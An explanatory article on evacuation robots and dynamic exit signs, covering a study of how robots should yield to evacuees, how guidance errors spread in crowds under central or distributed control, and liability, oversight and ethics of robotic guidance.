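*Beyond Collision Avoidance* argues for robots that yield to evacuees instead of leading them. In its experiment, 56 young adults each walked down a virtual hotel corridor 2.2 metres wide and met four robots during a fire alarm. They ranked four robot behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Pulling aside had the best average rank (1.29), followed by travelling along the walls (2.25), stopping (2.91) and driving down the middle (3.55).

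In corridors with alcoves, participants felt more delayed when robots travelled along the walls without using the alcoves, even though the robots did not obstruct them. People seem to expect a robot to move into an obvious space, as a considerate person would.

None of these robots guided anyone, so the experiment does not show whether yielding to people would save more lives than guiding them. It is most relevant to cleaning and delivery robots, which do not need to guide people.

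### What buildings use now

Dynamic signs are already on the market. University Alliance's *Transformative knowledge* (2016) reported that the British company Evaclite was quoting to install thousands of them. The company Advanced offers signs with green arrows and red crosses for places such as hospitals and stadiums. Its *Dynamic Safety Signage Systems* advertises that they show the safest route "at all times", though that depends on the information the signs receive.

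Automatic route selection is less mature. The Barcelona trials used real signs and a real crowd but simulated the fire detection system. NIST reports that dynamic displays are being tested in some buildings with sensor networks, but its researchers expect technologies like Safe Step to take five to ten years to appear. Widespread use would also require regulatory approval and reliability testing.

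Guide robots appear to have directed people only in experiments. Wagner would start with cleaning robots that drive to a nearby post when an alarm sounds, then let firefighters take remote control of them. Robots that lead people out would come later, once they were affordable and could perceive their surroundings well enough.

### How far one wrong direction spreads

A shepherding robot that leads a visitor to a dead end endangers one person, who will discover the error on reaching the wall. An outdated map or outdated information about the fire could cause this. The simulated robots in *PA-SaR* initially record unseen places as clear and keep their last reading of places they have left. They also record a confidence score for each reading. A guide robot that ignored these scores could send someone into a corridor that had filled with smoke since its last reading.

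In a crowd, the same error can affect people who never see the robot. Wagner cites earlier work in which guiding a small percentage of evacuees greatly improved survival. A few misinformed evacuees could probably mislead many others in the same way. In Moussaïd and colleagues' stressful virtual evacuation, most uninformed people quickly went the same way. Someone at the back of such a crowd could not see a warning light on the robot. If the people in front reached a locked door, those behind would make it hard for them to turn round.

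A central fault can misdirect a whole floor at once. The Barcelona signs were coordinated to give consistent directions based on a single calculation. If that calculation had been wrong, an evacuee who compared signs would still have found that they agreed, so their agreement was weaker evidence that they were right than agreement between independent guides would be.

Central control changes the risk. Suppose a floor holds 300 people, 50 at each of six junctions, and each guidance decision has a 2% chance of being wrong.

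| | Six robots deciding separately | One computer directing all six |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one direction is wrong | 11% | 2% |
| People misdirected when that happens | Usually 50 | 300 |
| Average number misdirected per fire | 6 | 6 |

If two-thirds of people obeyed, as in the last Barcelona trial, a typical error by one robot would send about 33 people the wrong way, and an error by the central computer would send 200. Central control makes errors rarer but much larger. It may also reduce the average harm, because a computer with readings from the whole floor should make fewer mistakes than a robot with readings from only one corridor. But six robots with the same software and the same outdated map could also all fail together.

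### Liability, ethics and safeguards

Legal liability is one reason for the proposal that robots should keep clear. It could be hard to assign after people are directed the wrong way. The manufacturer may have written poor software, the building's owner may have closed a corridor without updating the map, or a controller may have chosen the wrong plan.

GETAWAY leaves the final decision to a human controller, which at least makes clear who chose the route. But the controller receives a ranked list during an emergency and could overtrust it, as an evacuee might overtrust a robot. In the simulated drone task of Rice and colleagues, people under time pressure depended more on an automated aid even when it was unreliable. Human approval is most useful when the controller can check the plan against something else, such as live pictures of the corridor. Wagner is similarly concerned that firefighters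 may feel less urgency if they believe robots are getting everyone out.

Under Wagner's principle of doing no harm, developers would have to show that a guide robot is safe before anyone installed it. He also recommends testing robots every year, like other emergency equipment. A robot's map could still be wrong for months between yearly tests, so owners should also test after any building work that changes a route.

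The dynamic sign in the 2014 study was designed to fail safely. If its lights fail, an ordinary exit sign remains. This fallback is sensible for most fires, but it would direct people towards the danger if the lights were supposed to cross out that exit.

Ethics also limits how a robot should persuade people. Wagner thinks it may order them to leave, but that threatening them is likely unethical and that lying to them generally is too. He allows that a robot might withhold distressing news, such as a relative's death, as rescuers sometimes do. If robots could one day carry the injured, someone would have to decide whom to move first, and Wagner wants scientists and the public to agree on rules beforehand.

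Designers of existing sign systems already face a version of this choice. GETAWAY's program counts stairs among the factors in its ranking, so its designers must decide how heavily to weigh them against a faster evacuation for everyone else. This decision matters most to people who cannot use stairs. Language can also put some people at a disadvantage. Wagner points out that English-only instructions could lower the survival rate of people who don't speak English, and recommends that robots combine speech with gestures, lights and signs.
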